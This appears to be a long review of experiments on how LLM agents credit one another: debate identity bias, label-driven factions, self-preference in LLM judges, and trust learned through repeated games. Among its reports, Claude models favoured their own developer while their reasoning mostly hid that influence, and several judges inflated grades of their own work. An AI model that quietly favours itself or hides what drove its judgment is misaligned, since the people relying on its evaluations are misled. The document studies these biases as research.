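Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested this in debates among five such agents. Each agent answered a question, saw the answer of one peer and then answered again. The standard prompt told the agent which of the two answers was its own. The anonymised prompt listed both in random order as the opinions of agents. The researchers looked only at cases where the two answers differed, and calculated:

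gap = share of cases where the agent adopts the peer's answer − share where it keeps its own

identity bias = gap with labels − gap without labels

On medical exam questions with labels shown, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, it adopted the peer's answer 51.2% of the time and kept its own 48.8% of the time, a gap of 0.024. The identity bias is the difference between the two gaps, 0.584. The researchers tested five models on four sets of questions, and labels pushed agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations. Both exceptions involved a small Mistral model.

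This is over-crediting, since an answer gained weight just because it came from a peer. (Models that grade finished work often do the opposite and favor their own.) When the researchers hid the labels, the Qwen model gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often, but corrected a wrong answer after seeing a right one only 15% less often.

Yet hiding the labels left the accuracy of the debates largely unchanged. Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model of debate, in which agents running on the same language model draw their answers from the same distribution. An agent that gives its peer too much weight is then swapping its answer for one that is, on average, just as good, so neither the bias nor its removal changes the expected accuracy. The argument fails if the peer runs on a better or worse language model, because the weight an agent gives its peer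 then affects accuracy, and equal weights are no longer right.

### Model families as labels

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to a situation where agents from different developers know which developer made each agent. In this study from the Sapienza University of Rome, groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents ran on three, four or five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The families were Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM.

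The groups played two games. In Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader in each round, and the group succeeds if at least 75% of the votes go to one candidate within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents vote to remove each other one at a time until the group is down to a set size, and each removal requires roughly a two-thirds majority. After each vote, each agent sends its choice and a short message to two peers. The agents win or lose as a group, and no agent gains if its own family does well.

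The researchers ran each set-up 50 times and varied what they told the agents about each other. Some groups saw no family names and others saw the true ones. In a third condition, the researchers shuffled the names so that every agent had a false one. They also replaced the names with colours, such as teal and coral, which matched the real families in some runs and were shuffled in others.

To see who sided with whom, they built an agreement graph, which maps how often each agent's vote followed another's. If agent A writes to agent B in four rounds, and B votes the way A had in three of the rounds that follow, the link from A to B has a strength of 0.75. A standard algorithm used the number of such matches to sort the agents into clusters. They then compared the clusters with the labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI), a score that is about 0 if the two overlap no more than chance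 would produce and 1 if they coincide.

The researchers called a group factional only if its clusters matched the labels and its agents agreed more with same-label peers than with others. All 24 set-ups with true or shuffled family names in the two games met this standard, and none of the 12 without names did. The table gives the range of AMI scores across group sizes. The last column shows a repeat of the experiment with 9 and 12 agents on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

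| Labels shown | Leader Election | Exclusion | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.00–0.05 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Shuffled names: match with the names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Shuffled names: match with the real families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 | 0.07–0.17 |

Agents mislabelled as Qwen sided with other agents labelled Qwen, whatever models they ran on. Agents also formed factions when the labels were colours. In Exclusion, nine agents in equal groups with shuffled colours reached an AMI of 0.95, higher than any group with family names. The agents cannot have learned from training data that teal agents are reliable, so the developers' reputations are not needed to explain the factions.

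The models could statistically tell their own family's writing style from others', but the label decided whose vote they adopted. The researchers measured how probable each peer's messages were according to the receiving agent's own model. Messages from the same family were slightly more probable, by at most 0.07 nats (a unit of log-probability) per character. This difference appeared with or without labels, and it followed the real family when the labels were shuffled. The researchers then measured how probable the receiving agent's model made each peer's vote, given everything the agent had read. Same-family peers had a very small advantage without labels. The advantage grew when labels were visible, and it followed the false labels when they were shuffled.

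The factions hurt performance on the cooperative tasks. Groups with labels took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than groups without labels, and they succeeded 81% of the time instead of 96%. The effect was largest in Exclusion with 12 agents, where groups that saw true names succeeded only 61% as often as groups that saw none. With 25 agents, that game was so hard that only 8 of 100 groups without labels finished it, and no group with family names did.

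On GPQA-Diamond, the group elects a leader and submits the leader's answer. Groups that saw true family names answered correctly 9% less often than groups without labels when they had 9 agents, and 11% less often when they had 12. For example, a group that would score 60% without labels would score about 54% with them.

### What agreement says about belief

Agreement with same-label peers measures credibility only indirectly. Leader Election has no correct answer, because agents can choose any leader as long as enough of them pick the same one. An agent may therefore vote with its own label because that seems like an easy way to coordinate, without judging who is truthful. The strong effect of colours fits this explanation, although voting by label is a poor way to coordinate because it splits the agents into groups.

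The science questions are closer to a test of belief, because the agents choose whose answer the group submits. But an agent can vote for a peer without thinking that peer's answer is more likely to be right, and a group can fail either by electing a leader with a wrong answer or by electing nobody. The study shows that a visible label changes whom agents side with. It does not give the probability that a Gemma agent assigns to a claim from a Qwen agent, or compare that probability with the Qwen agent's accuracy. Del Giudice and colleagues tested only fairly small open-weight models, not the larger commercial ones that many companies rent.

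### Commercial models in a rating pipeline

In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), Dietrich tested commercial models using TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Three "advocates", one critical, one balanced and one charitable, score each statement from −2 to +2 on factual argument, respect for others and emotional appeal. If their scores differ enough, each advocate sees the other two's scores, reasons and model names, and may revise its own scores.

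Dietrich ran 30 statements through four groups, five times in each condition. In three of the groups, all the advocates ran on one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2. The fourth group had one advocate on each. For each revised score, he calculated:

movement towards peers = (second score − first score) × direction

The direction is +1 if the peers' average first score was above the advocate's own, and −1 if it was below. Ties do not count. For example, GPT-5.2 gave a score of 0 for factual argument to a statement that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without major job losses. Its peers gave −1 and 0, an average of −0.5, so the direction is −1. GPT-5.2 then changed its score to −1, so its movement is (−1) × (−1) = +1. The formula is crude, because it counts this as movement toward the peers even though GPT-5.2 went past their average and ended as far from it as before.

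Dietrich then compared the average movement when model names were visible with the average when he hid them, including the name of the model that supplied fact-checks:

| Group | Names visible | Names hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 |
| All Gemini | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 |
| All GPT | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 |
| Mixed | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 |

The differences are small compared with the spread between runs. The averages in the table have standard deviations between 0.18 and 0.28, while the largest difference is 0.087. Dietrich reports that none of the differences is statistically significant. When he hid the names only in the second round and left the fact-checker's visible, the differences shrank to between −0.018 and +0.003.

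Results also varied between identical runs. Dietrich ran the condition with all names visible twice, once for each comparison, with the same settings. The Gemini group's average was 0.407 the first time and 0.469 the second. That difference of 0.062 is bigger than the effect of hiding the names from that group. The mixed group's average also changed more between the two runs than it did when the names were hidden.

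Dietrich's data are too noisy to show how visible names affect deference. They are compatible with no effect and with a modest effect in either direction. He nevertheless argues from the signs of the estimated effects that visible names make single-model groups more deferential and mixed groups less so, and he recommends mixed groups as more robust.

The advocates clearly moved towards their peers whether or not names were shown, so most of the movement must have a cause other than the names. The peers' scores and arguments are the obvious candidate. Some of the movement may be chance, because an advocate whose first score was unusually high or low would probably give a more typical one the second time, even without seeing anyone else's. Having advocates rescore alone would have measured this.

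Names split the Sapienza groups sharply but had little effect on the TRUST advocates, possibly because names matter most when a listener has little other evidence. The TRUST advocates had fixed roles and a statement to judge, while the agents in Leader Election had almost nothing to go on except each other. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same models in both settings.

### Personas, companies and brands

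Experiments with invented characters support the idea that names matter more when the question is hard. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents short personas, such as a 35-year-old software engineer, and showed them an identically worded wrong answer from a peer with either a similar or a dissimilar persona. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 38.3% of the time when the peer was similar and 30.8% when the peer was dissimilar. The gap was 5.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.9 for a small Qwen model.

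When Lei and colleagues had two peers give different wrong answers, GPT-4o favoured the peer whose persona was similar to its own, more strongly so in subjects where it was less accurate on its own. Hiding the personas nearly eliminated this favouritism. The personas describe imaginary people, though, and an agent told that it is a software engineer may be playing the part of someone who prefers other software engineers.

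In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) showed models a post arguing that language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They asked how likely it was that any company would reach AGI with language models, and varied only which real AI company was tagged at the end of the post. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the tag was Anthropic, their own developer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude's reasoning mostly did not mention the tag's influence. Because the tagged company was part of the subject and did not write the post, the result concerns a model's bias toward or against its developer more than its trust in a speaker.

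The same researchers also had coding agents score a file of answers that one model had written but that were labelled as coming from several. All the agents gave higher scores to answers labelled with a more capable model's name, which would be a reasonable starting guess if the labels were true. But Claude Code also scored answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's above those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers.

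Names can carry useful information, and models use some of it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models chose between articles, research papers or products with equivalent content but different named sources. The models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision. They correctly treated credibility as depending on the kind of claim.

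Other choices made less sense. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by its full name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Some models preferred news sources with fewer followers. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit a name that models prefer.

### Should agents see each other's names?

Del Giudice and colleagues propose hiding model families from the agents but showing them to the orchestrator, which needs them to assign work and trace faults. Agents would still see descriptions of what their peers can do when the task requires it. The change requires no retraining, and in the Sapienza experiments, groups without labels succeeded more often and at lower cost.

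Telling agents to ignore names is less dependable. An instruction to judge answers only on their factual merit worked best of the three remedies Lei and colleagues tested, but Khan and colleagues found that similar instructions largely failed. Betley and colleagues found that asking for fair ratings removed Claude Code's bias but not Codex's.

The objection is that models do differ in reliability, and hiding the name discards whatever it reveals about this. Say that one agent is right 92% of the time and another 55%, and that they disagree on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the better agent is the one that is right in about 90% of such disagreements:

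(0.92 × 0.45) / (0.92 × 0.45 + 0.08 × 0.55) = 0.904

A listener that knows which agent is which can be right 90% of the time by siding with the better one. Without names or any other information, it can only guess. If someone has swapped the names and the listener relies on them, it will be right only about 10% of the time.

Most of these experiments ruled out this gain, so it is unclear how often real agents could achieve it. Bajaj and Tiganj made every source equally accurate, and Choi and colleagues' main experiments paired each agent with a copy of itself. Choi and colleagues also tested a "doctor" persona on medical questions, to see whether anonymity stops agents from relying on an expert. Hiding the labels cut agreement by a third for both the doctor and a generic assistant. But both personas were right about 80% of the time, so agents had no reason to prefer the doctor, and they agreed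 with the assistant more.

The GPQA-Diamond experiment is the best available test because its agents ran on different models, which probably differed in accuracy. The groups did worse with true names, even though the names could have helped them find the best answer. A plausible reason is that a family name such as "Nemotron" is a poor guide to reliability for an agent that has never seen that family's results.

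That suggests an operator could hide an agent's model family and instead state how often the agent has been right on this kind of task. None of these studies tried this, and it might have little effect, because the models in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study barely favoured the more reliable of two news sites when they revised their answers.

Agents can hide their model families and still be identifiable as individuals. The Sapienza agents without family labels could tell their peers apart, because they had to vote for them and choose whom to write to, and no factions formed. The factions came from tags that several agents shared. An agent could therefore keep a record of how reliable "agent 7" has been without knowing which model agent 7 runs on.

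Unlike the family name, it would still not show that two agents run on the same model and may share mistakes. A listener that cannot see the family cannot give less weight to their agreement for this reason. Inside one company's system, the orchestrator can do so if it knows the families and combines the answers itself. But when a shopper's agent deals with a shop's agent, there may be no orchestrator that both sides trust, and the shopper's agent has to judge how much weight to give agreement from whatever the shop chooses to reveal.

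## Experiments in which models grade other developers' models

Before an agent uses another agent's work, it often has to decide how good that work is. Researchers study this decision by asking one model, the judge, to score or rank work by several models, or to pick the best. Some of the work comes from the judge or its model family, and the rest comes from other developers' models. To check whether the grades are fair, researchers compare them with known answers or with grades from human experts or outside judges.

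Grades matter to credibility because they affect how much an agent relies on the work being graded. If Claude grades GPT's reports lower than they deserve, an agent running on Claude will probably trust an agent running on GPT too little.

### Separating bias from quality

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or output labelled as its own, higher than its quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own work may be right. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all the answers without being told which model wrote each one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. But across all eight judges, Opus's answers came first 69% of the time, so much of its preference was probably deserved.

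Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated quality from bias with a regression, which splits each score a judge gives into parts:

judge's score = judge's baseline + β × human score + γ (own work only) + λ (work by relatives only)

Here β measures how closely the judge's scores follow those of human experts. The self-bias γ is the bonus a judge gives its own work when the human score is the same, and the family-bias λ is the bonus it gives the work of other models in its family. The full equation also adjusts for which quality the judge is scoring, such as completeness or correctness.

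In an example from the paper, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the baseline is zero. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. If the judge's answers were instead worse than the other model's by 0.31 on the human scale, the judge would give both models about the same average score, and anyone who looked only at the judge's scores would miss the bias.

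Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had trained people and the same nine models score them. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so even a bias of 0.02 could change which of two good models scored higher. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

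The method treats the human scores as the true quality. If a judge scores a style higher than people do and also writes in that style, the regression counts this preference as self-bias. Neither adjusting for length nor replacing the human scores with scores from an outside model family changed the estimates much, but other differences in style could still affect them.

### Swapping in another model's mistake

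A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by changing the author of the mistake. They first had a judge choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and asked again. The difference is the part of the preference that depends on the answer being the judge's own:

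excess = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

These are three of the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |

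The second column shows that Llama 3.1 8B accepts another model's mistakes as readily as its own, so the first column alone would overstate its bias towards itself. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline set by other models' mistakes, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining bias was concentrated in larger models, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

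The swap is imperfect because one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, their results were similar but less precise. Open-ended tasks had no right answer, so they used other models to decide which response was worse.

The other 90% is still a problem for a listener. Qwen 2.5 72B gave 43% of its vote to another model's wrong answer even when a right answer appeared beside it. Such over-crediting can benefit a speaker from any developer.

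### True and false labels

Researchers can also keep the work the same and change the name of its author. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) did this with 30 short blog posts, ten each by ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The same three models scored every post and voted for the best one on each topic. They did so with no author labels, with true labels and with false labels.

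Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes when they had no label, 11% when the labels truthfully named Gemini, and 51% when the labels named Claude. This suggests that a model's reputation can outweigh self-preference, but the labels on the competing posts also changed each time, so the name on Gemini's posts may not explain the whole change. Across the experiment, labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality scores by up to 12. The sample was small and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so these figures are best read as a rough record of how three models behaved in mid-2025.

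Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, kept reputation from influencing the judges by using labels without names, which read only "your own selection" or "another language model". They also kept writing style from influencing the judges by having each of ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The judges scored these choices on qualities such as originality and coherence.

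Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues found no significant self-preference after they excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. They also found no significant self-preference overall in a second analysis, which kept all ten judges and allowed the bias to differ between them.

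The preference returned when the researchers added labels saying who had made each selection. They paired each judge's own selections with others' selections that it had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher under the first label, while the true author made a difference of only 0.02 points, which was not significant. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. GPT-5.5 only marked down work labelled as another model's, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only marked up work labelled as their own, and most of the others did both.

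The effect was smaller when the same judges scored research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Graders therefore tend to mark down another model's work, whereas the debating agents in the previous section gave a peer's answer too much weight.

### What a model takes to be itself

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, studied what a model treats as its own. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each word. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 98% of its pairings. Through the API, where the model gets no information about its identity, it did so in 53%, which is close to chance.

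The researchers then added one line to the system prompt. GPT-4o favoured GPT in 94% of pairings when the line truthfully identified it as ChatGPT, but in 0.2% when the line falsely identified it as Gemini. The preference also reversed in most other tests with false identities, and models even favoured an invented model, Kingo, when the prompt gave them that identity. Lehr and colleagues report that self-preference also affected models' evaluations of job candidates and AI technologies.

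Matching words to names is a very different task from judging whether to believe a delivery date, and GPT-4o is an old model. But the result matters when an operator gives a rented model a new name. If a shop runs its agent on Gemini and the system prompt names the agent after the shop, the agent might favour the shop's name over Google's. Knowing the developer would then not be enough to predict which speakers the agent favours.

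### Bias without names

In the medical study, every judge favoured its own answers even though their authors' names were hidden. Ansari and colleagues used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. To keep quality out of the comparison, they took one answer at a time and asked how differently its own author ranked it:

rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own author

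First place is rank 1, so a positive number means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. The average was 1.22 places out of eight. This slightly overstates how far each model moved its own answer, because a model that promotes its own answer also pushes others down. If self-promotion were the only distortion in the rankings, an average promotion of 1.07 places would produce a rank bias of 1.22.

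The study also compared scores on a five-point scale and counted how often a judge placed its own answer above a competitor's. The three measures often disagree:

| Judge | Rank bias | Own score compared with outside judges' | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 places | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 places | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 places | +0.02 | 99.4% |
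| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 places | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than outside judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, presumably because it graded other models' answers even more strictly. Qwen 3.8 27B's answers were weak, so it rarely ranked them above competitors', but it still placed them slightly higher than the outside judges did.

Showing judges the names of the models that wrote the answers to 200 of the questions reduced the average rank bias from 1.24 to 1.15 places. This seems to conflict with the label effect that Chae and colleagues found, possibly because their labels told each judge directly which work was its own. The medical judges saw model names and were told to act as expert doctors, so a judge may not have known that "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to itself. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API which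 version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

Doctors have not yet checked the medical rankings, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher than the other judges did. But the eight judges often placed different answers first, so they cannot all have been right every time.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar preference for models from the judge's own family. Judges from four older open-weight families chose the better of two answers, and no judge graded an answer it had written itself. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support (their share of wins, with split verdicts counted as half), while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. The Yi judge therefore favoured its family by 7.6 points, even though its support appeared neutral. Qwen's judge favoured its family by the same margin, although its 62.0% support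 for Qwen's answers looked much more biased. Across the four families, judges favoured their own by an average of 6.7 points.

Much of this preference may come from familiarity. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that the judge's own model assigned to each answer's text. Per token, text from the judge's family was about twice as probable as text from other families. Adding this measure to their statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Adjusting for labels that people gave to some of the answers did not reduce the effect.

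The order of the answers was a larger source of error. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55% of the time. An agent that compares two offers only once may therefore be influenced more by their order than by who wrote them.

### Little or no bias

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in copies of 30 scientific papers and had AI systems review the copies. Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then compared each review with a list of the planted errors to decide which ones it had caught.

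On average, judges from the reviewer's own model family, such as a Claude judge assessing a Claude reviewer, credited it with slightly fewer catches than the other two judges did, whereas favouritism would have produced more. The difference was 1.37 percentage points on astrophysics papers and 0.17 on machine-learning papers, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test would not detect a preference that all three judges shared, such as one for a certain style of review.

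In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had four models choose security measures to protect computer networks on a limited budget. The same four models then graded the plans without being told which model had written each one. Gemini and Grok rated their own plans slightly higher, a self-preference the paper describes as moderate.

The judges made bigger mistakes for other reasons. Of the four models' plans, Claude's came closest to the lowest risk attainable under the study's assumptions but received the lowest average grade. The judges underrated them most on the more complicated networks. They also graded a poor plan much higher when it was called "optimal". Any agent can describe its own work that way, whichever developer's model it runs on.

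### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that some judges had the answer in front of them and others did not. Zubeldia and colleagues gave their judges a list of errors to look for, and the judges' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.93. In another part of the study, judges had to decide without a list whether a reviewer's general complaint about an unaltered paper was justified. Those verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, which leaves much more room for a judge's own preferences. The test for family preference covered only the task with the list.

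Some of Roytburg and colleagues' judges favoured their own mistakes on MMLU, even though every question has a right answer. The judges had to work out that answer for themselves. Similarly, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were unusually biased when they scored correctness. A model that treats a false statement as true is likely both to write it and to mark it as correct. This would be a mistake rather than favouritism, but the grades would look the same.

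Most of those judges showed less self-bias on summaries than on open questions, perhaps because a judge can compare a summary with the original text. But the summaries came from older datasets, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that training on that data may instead explain the lower bias.

The kind of work being judged also seems to matter. Chae and colleagues' unlabelled selections had no answer key, yet self-preference disappeared after their adjustments. No model had written any of the sentences, so the judges had no familiar prose to favour. This fits the role of familiarity in Awuni and colleagues' results.

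The results also clash partly because the studies measure bias differently. A yes-or-no decision about a planted error depends little on taste, whereas a strict ranking forces the judge to separate answers it considers almost equal. Five of the eight models in the medical study had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, so a slight preference could move an answer several places. None of these studies had the same judges grade the same work both with and without an answer key, which would test the explanation directly.

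If it is right, hiding names will remove only the bias that labels cause. An operator could reduce the remaining bias by giving the judge something to check the work against, or by using judges from several model families. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also propose estimating a judge's bias on a sample that people have scored, then subtracting that bias from later grades.

### What a grade leaves out

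The judges in these experiments faced no penalty for being wrong. A buyer's agent that accepts a bad report loses its user's money, so it might read more carefully or demand more proof. The judges also had no record of how each author had performed before.

The judges in most of these studies also could not investigate, for example by running the code, calling the shop or asking the author a question. The experiments therefore do not show when a model would spend effort checking another's work or what it would do with the result.

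A grade also reflects more than whether the judge believes a report. A judge can give a report four out of five because it is clear and complete while doubting its main claim. Few of these studies asked for the probability that a particular statement was true. Some claims, such as the shop agent's report of a refund, contain almost nothing to grade.

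## Experiments in which agents can learn who is reliable

An agent that deals with the same partners repeatedly can see whose claims turn out to be true, which the judges in the grading experiments could not do. Researchers have tested whether agents learn from this experience, and whether what they learn changes whom they rely on and what they check.

### Paying to check a teammate

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how much an agent spends on checking its teammates. Four agents have to escape from a room by submitting a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which supplies one part. For the other parts, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or submit a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent,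 and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random, so checking for too long is also dangerous. Each agent starts with four coins, and an agent that escapes scores the number it has left.

Agents A, B and C ran on the model under test. D was a script that got the fourth puzzle right or wrong on a schedule set by Chen. Nobody told the other agents when D was wrong, so they had to infer it from a check that produced a conflicting answer or from a password that failed.

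Some models check a lot whoever their partners are. Chen therefore also ran each model without any memory of earlier games, and used that as the baseline:

trust formed = checks per game without memory − checks per game with memory

In the runs with memory, agents carried a running summary from one game to the next. Chen tested two snapshots each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

| Snapshot | Checks per game: no memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only | Share of checks on D: no memory | D wrong in game 1 only |
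|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was reliable, the first four snapshots cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how often it checked. GPT-5.4 mini made fewer checks, but Chen calls the drop statistically significant in one place and indistinguishable from zero in another.

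Most of the checks that the agents dropped were on teammates that ran on the same model as the listener, not on D. GPT-5.1 made 2.38 fewer checks per game, but its checks on D fell only from about 0.20 to 0.06. Opus made 3.53 fewer, of which about 1.0 were on D. The drop therefore measures growing trust in the whole team more than trust in the one partner whose record Chen controlled.

After D got its puzzle wrong in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their checks at D. The two Claude models did not, and Chen describes them as rechecking the whole team, including teammates that had made no mistake. Sonnet, however, made about as many checks per game after this single failure (2.19) as it did with a reliable D (2.20). When D failed in games 4 and 5, after three reliable games, Sonnet's checks rose to 2.87 per game and Opus's rose from 1.33 to 2.51.

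Trust recovered more slowly than it had first formed, and the timing of the failures affected how long suspicion lasted. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D in the games D got right. When D failed in games 1 and 5, Sonnet aimed 24% at D, about the same as after one failure. Opus's figures were 53% and 37%. The averages for failures in games 1 and 5 include the three games between the failures, which could explain part of the gap for Opus but little of it for Sonnet.

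A listener that only counted failures would treat both schedules alike, and one that gave recent failures more weight would be more suspicious after the failure in game 5. Chen suggests that agents remember a partner as a short story, and that two failures in a row make a clearer story than two separate ones. Two failures in a row can reasonably suggest a fault that is still there, but the nine correct games that followed should have weakened that suspicion.

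GPT-5.1 scored highest on all six schedules, from 3.80 coins per agent per game with a reliable D to 2.60 when D failed in the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest on all six, between 0.69 and 1.17. In the runs where D sometimes failed, 99% of the deaths among Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents happened because nobody had submitted a password. The ranking of the other models varied by schedule. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 3.79 with a reliable D to 1.92 after two early failures in a row, while Sonnet's fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

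Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safe policy. That is true here, but D was wrong in at most three of eleven games, so trusting it was usually right. With a partner that was wrong half the time, the models that were quick to trust might have done worst. The scores also reflect more than learning. GPT-5.4 mini learned little about D but outscored both Claude models when D was reliable, because it made few checks from the start.

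The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable D and ten for each schedule with failures, so the differences between models are only descriptive. The experiment shows that snapshots from one developer can learn very differently, as Google's two did. D carried no developer label, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent learns faster about a partner from its own developer than about one from another.

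### Which checks are worth buying

An agent that learns to check a reliable partner less often may still check too much or too little. By the threshold in the theory section, the right amount of checking depends on the resources a check takes and the loss from accepting a false claim. Chu and Huang built 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best action at each of three steps. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

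In 32 scenarios, the best first move was not to buy a test of either partner. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models together bought 108 unnecessary tests. Of these, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision.

Models also overlooked ways to learn that would have lowered their total expected cost. In one scenario, an agent can follow one adviser's route, at an expected immediate cost of 1.860, or reserve two advisers' routes, at 1.837. Reserving both reveals only that at least one route worked, while following one adviser reveals whether that adviser was right. Learning this lowers the expected cost over all three steps from 9.282 to 8.681. In 14 of the 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower immediate cost.

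Seven of these scenarios had a matching version in which the agent could buy similar information as an explicit audit. Sonnet 5 bought the audit in all seven, although it had passed up the information each time it came from ordinary work. Judged by how often it checked, Sonnet 5 would seem keen to learn about its partners in the audit version and indifferent in the other. Chu and Huang therefore argue that how often an agent checks is a poor measure of whether its trust is calibrated.

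In another scenario, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash responded to evidence about a partner in the right direction but bought too much protection each time. The cheapest choice was to keep the partner's basic contract after a success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Both models chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

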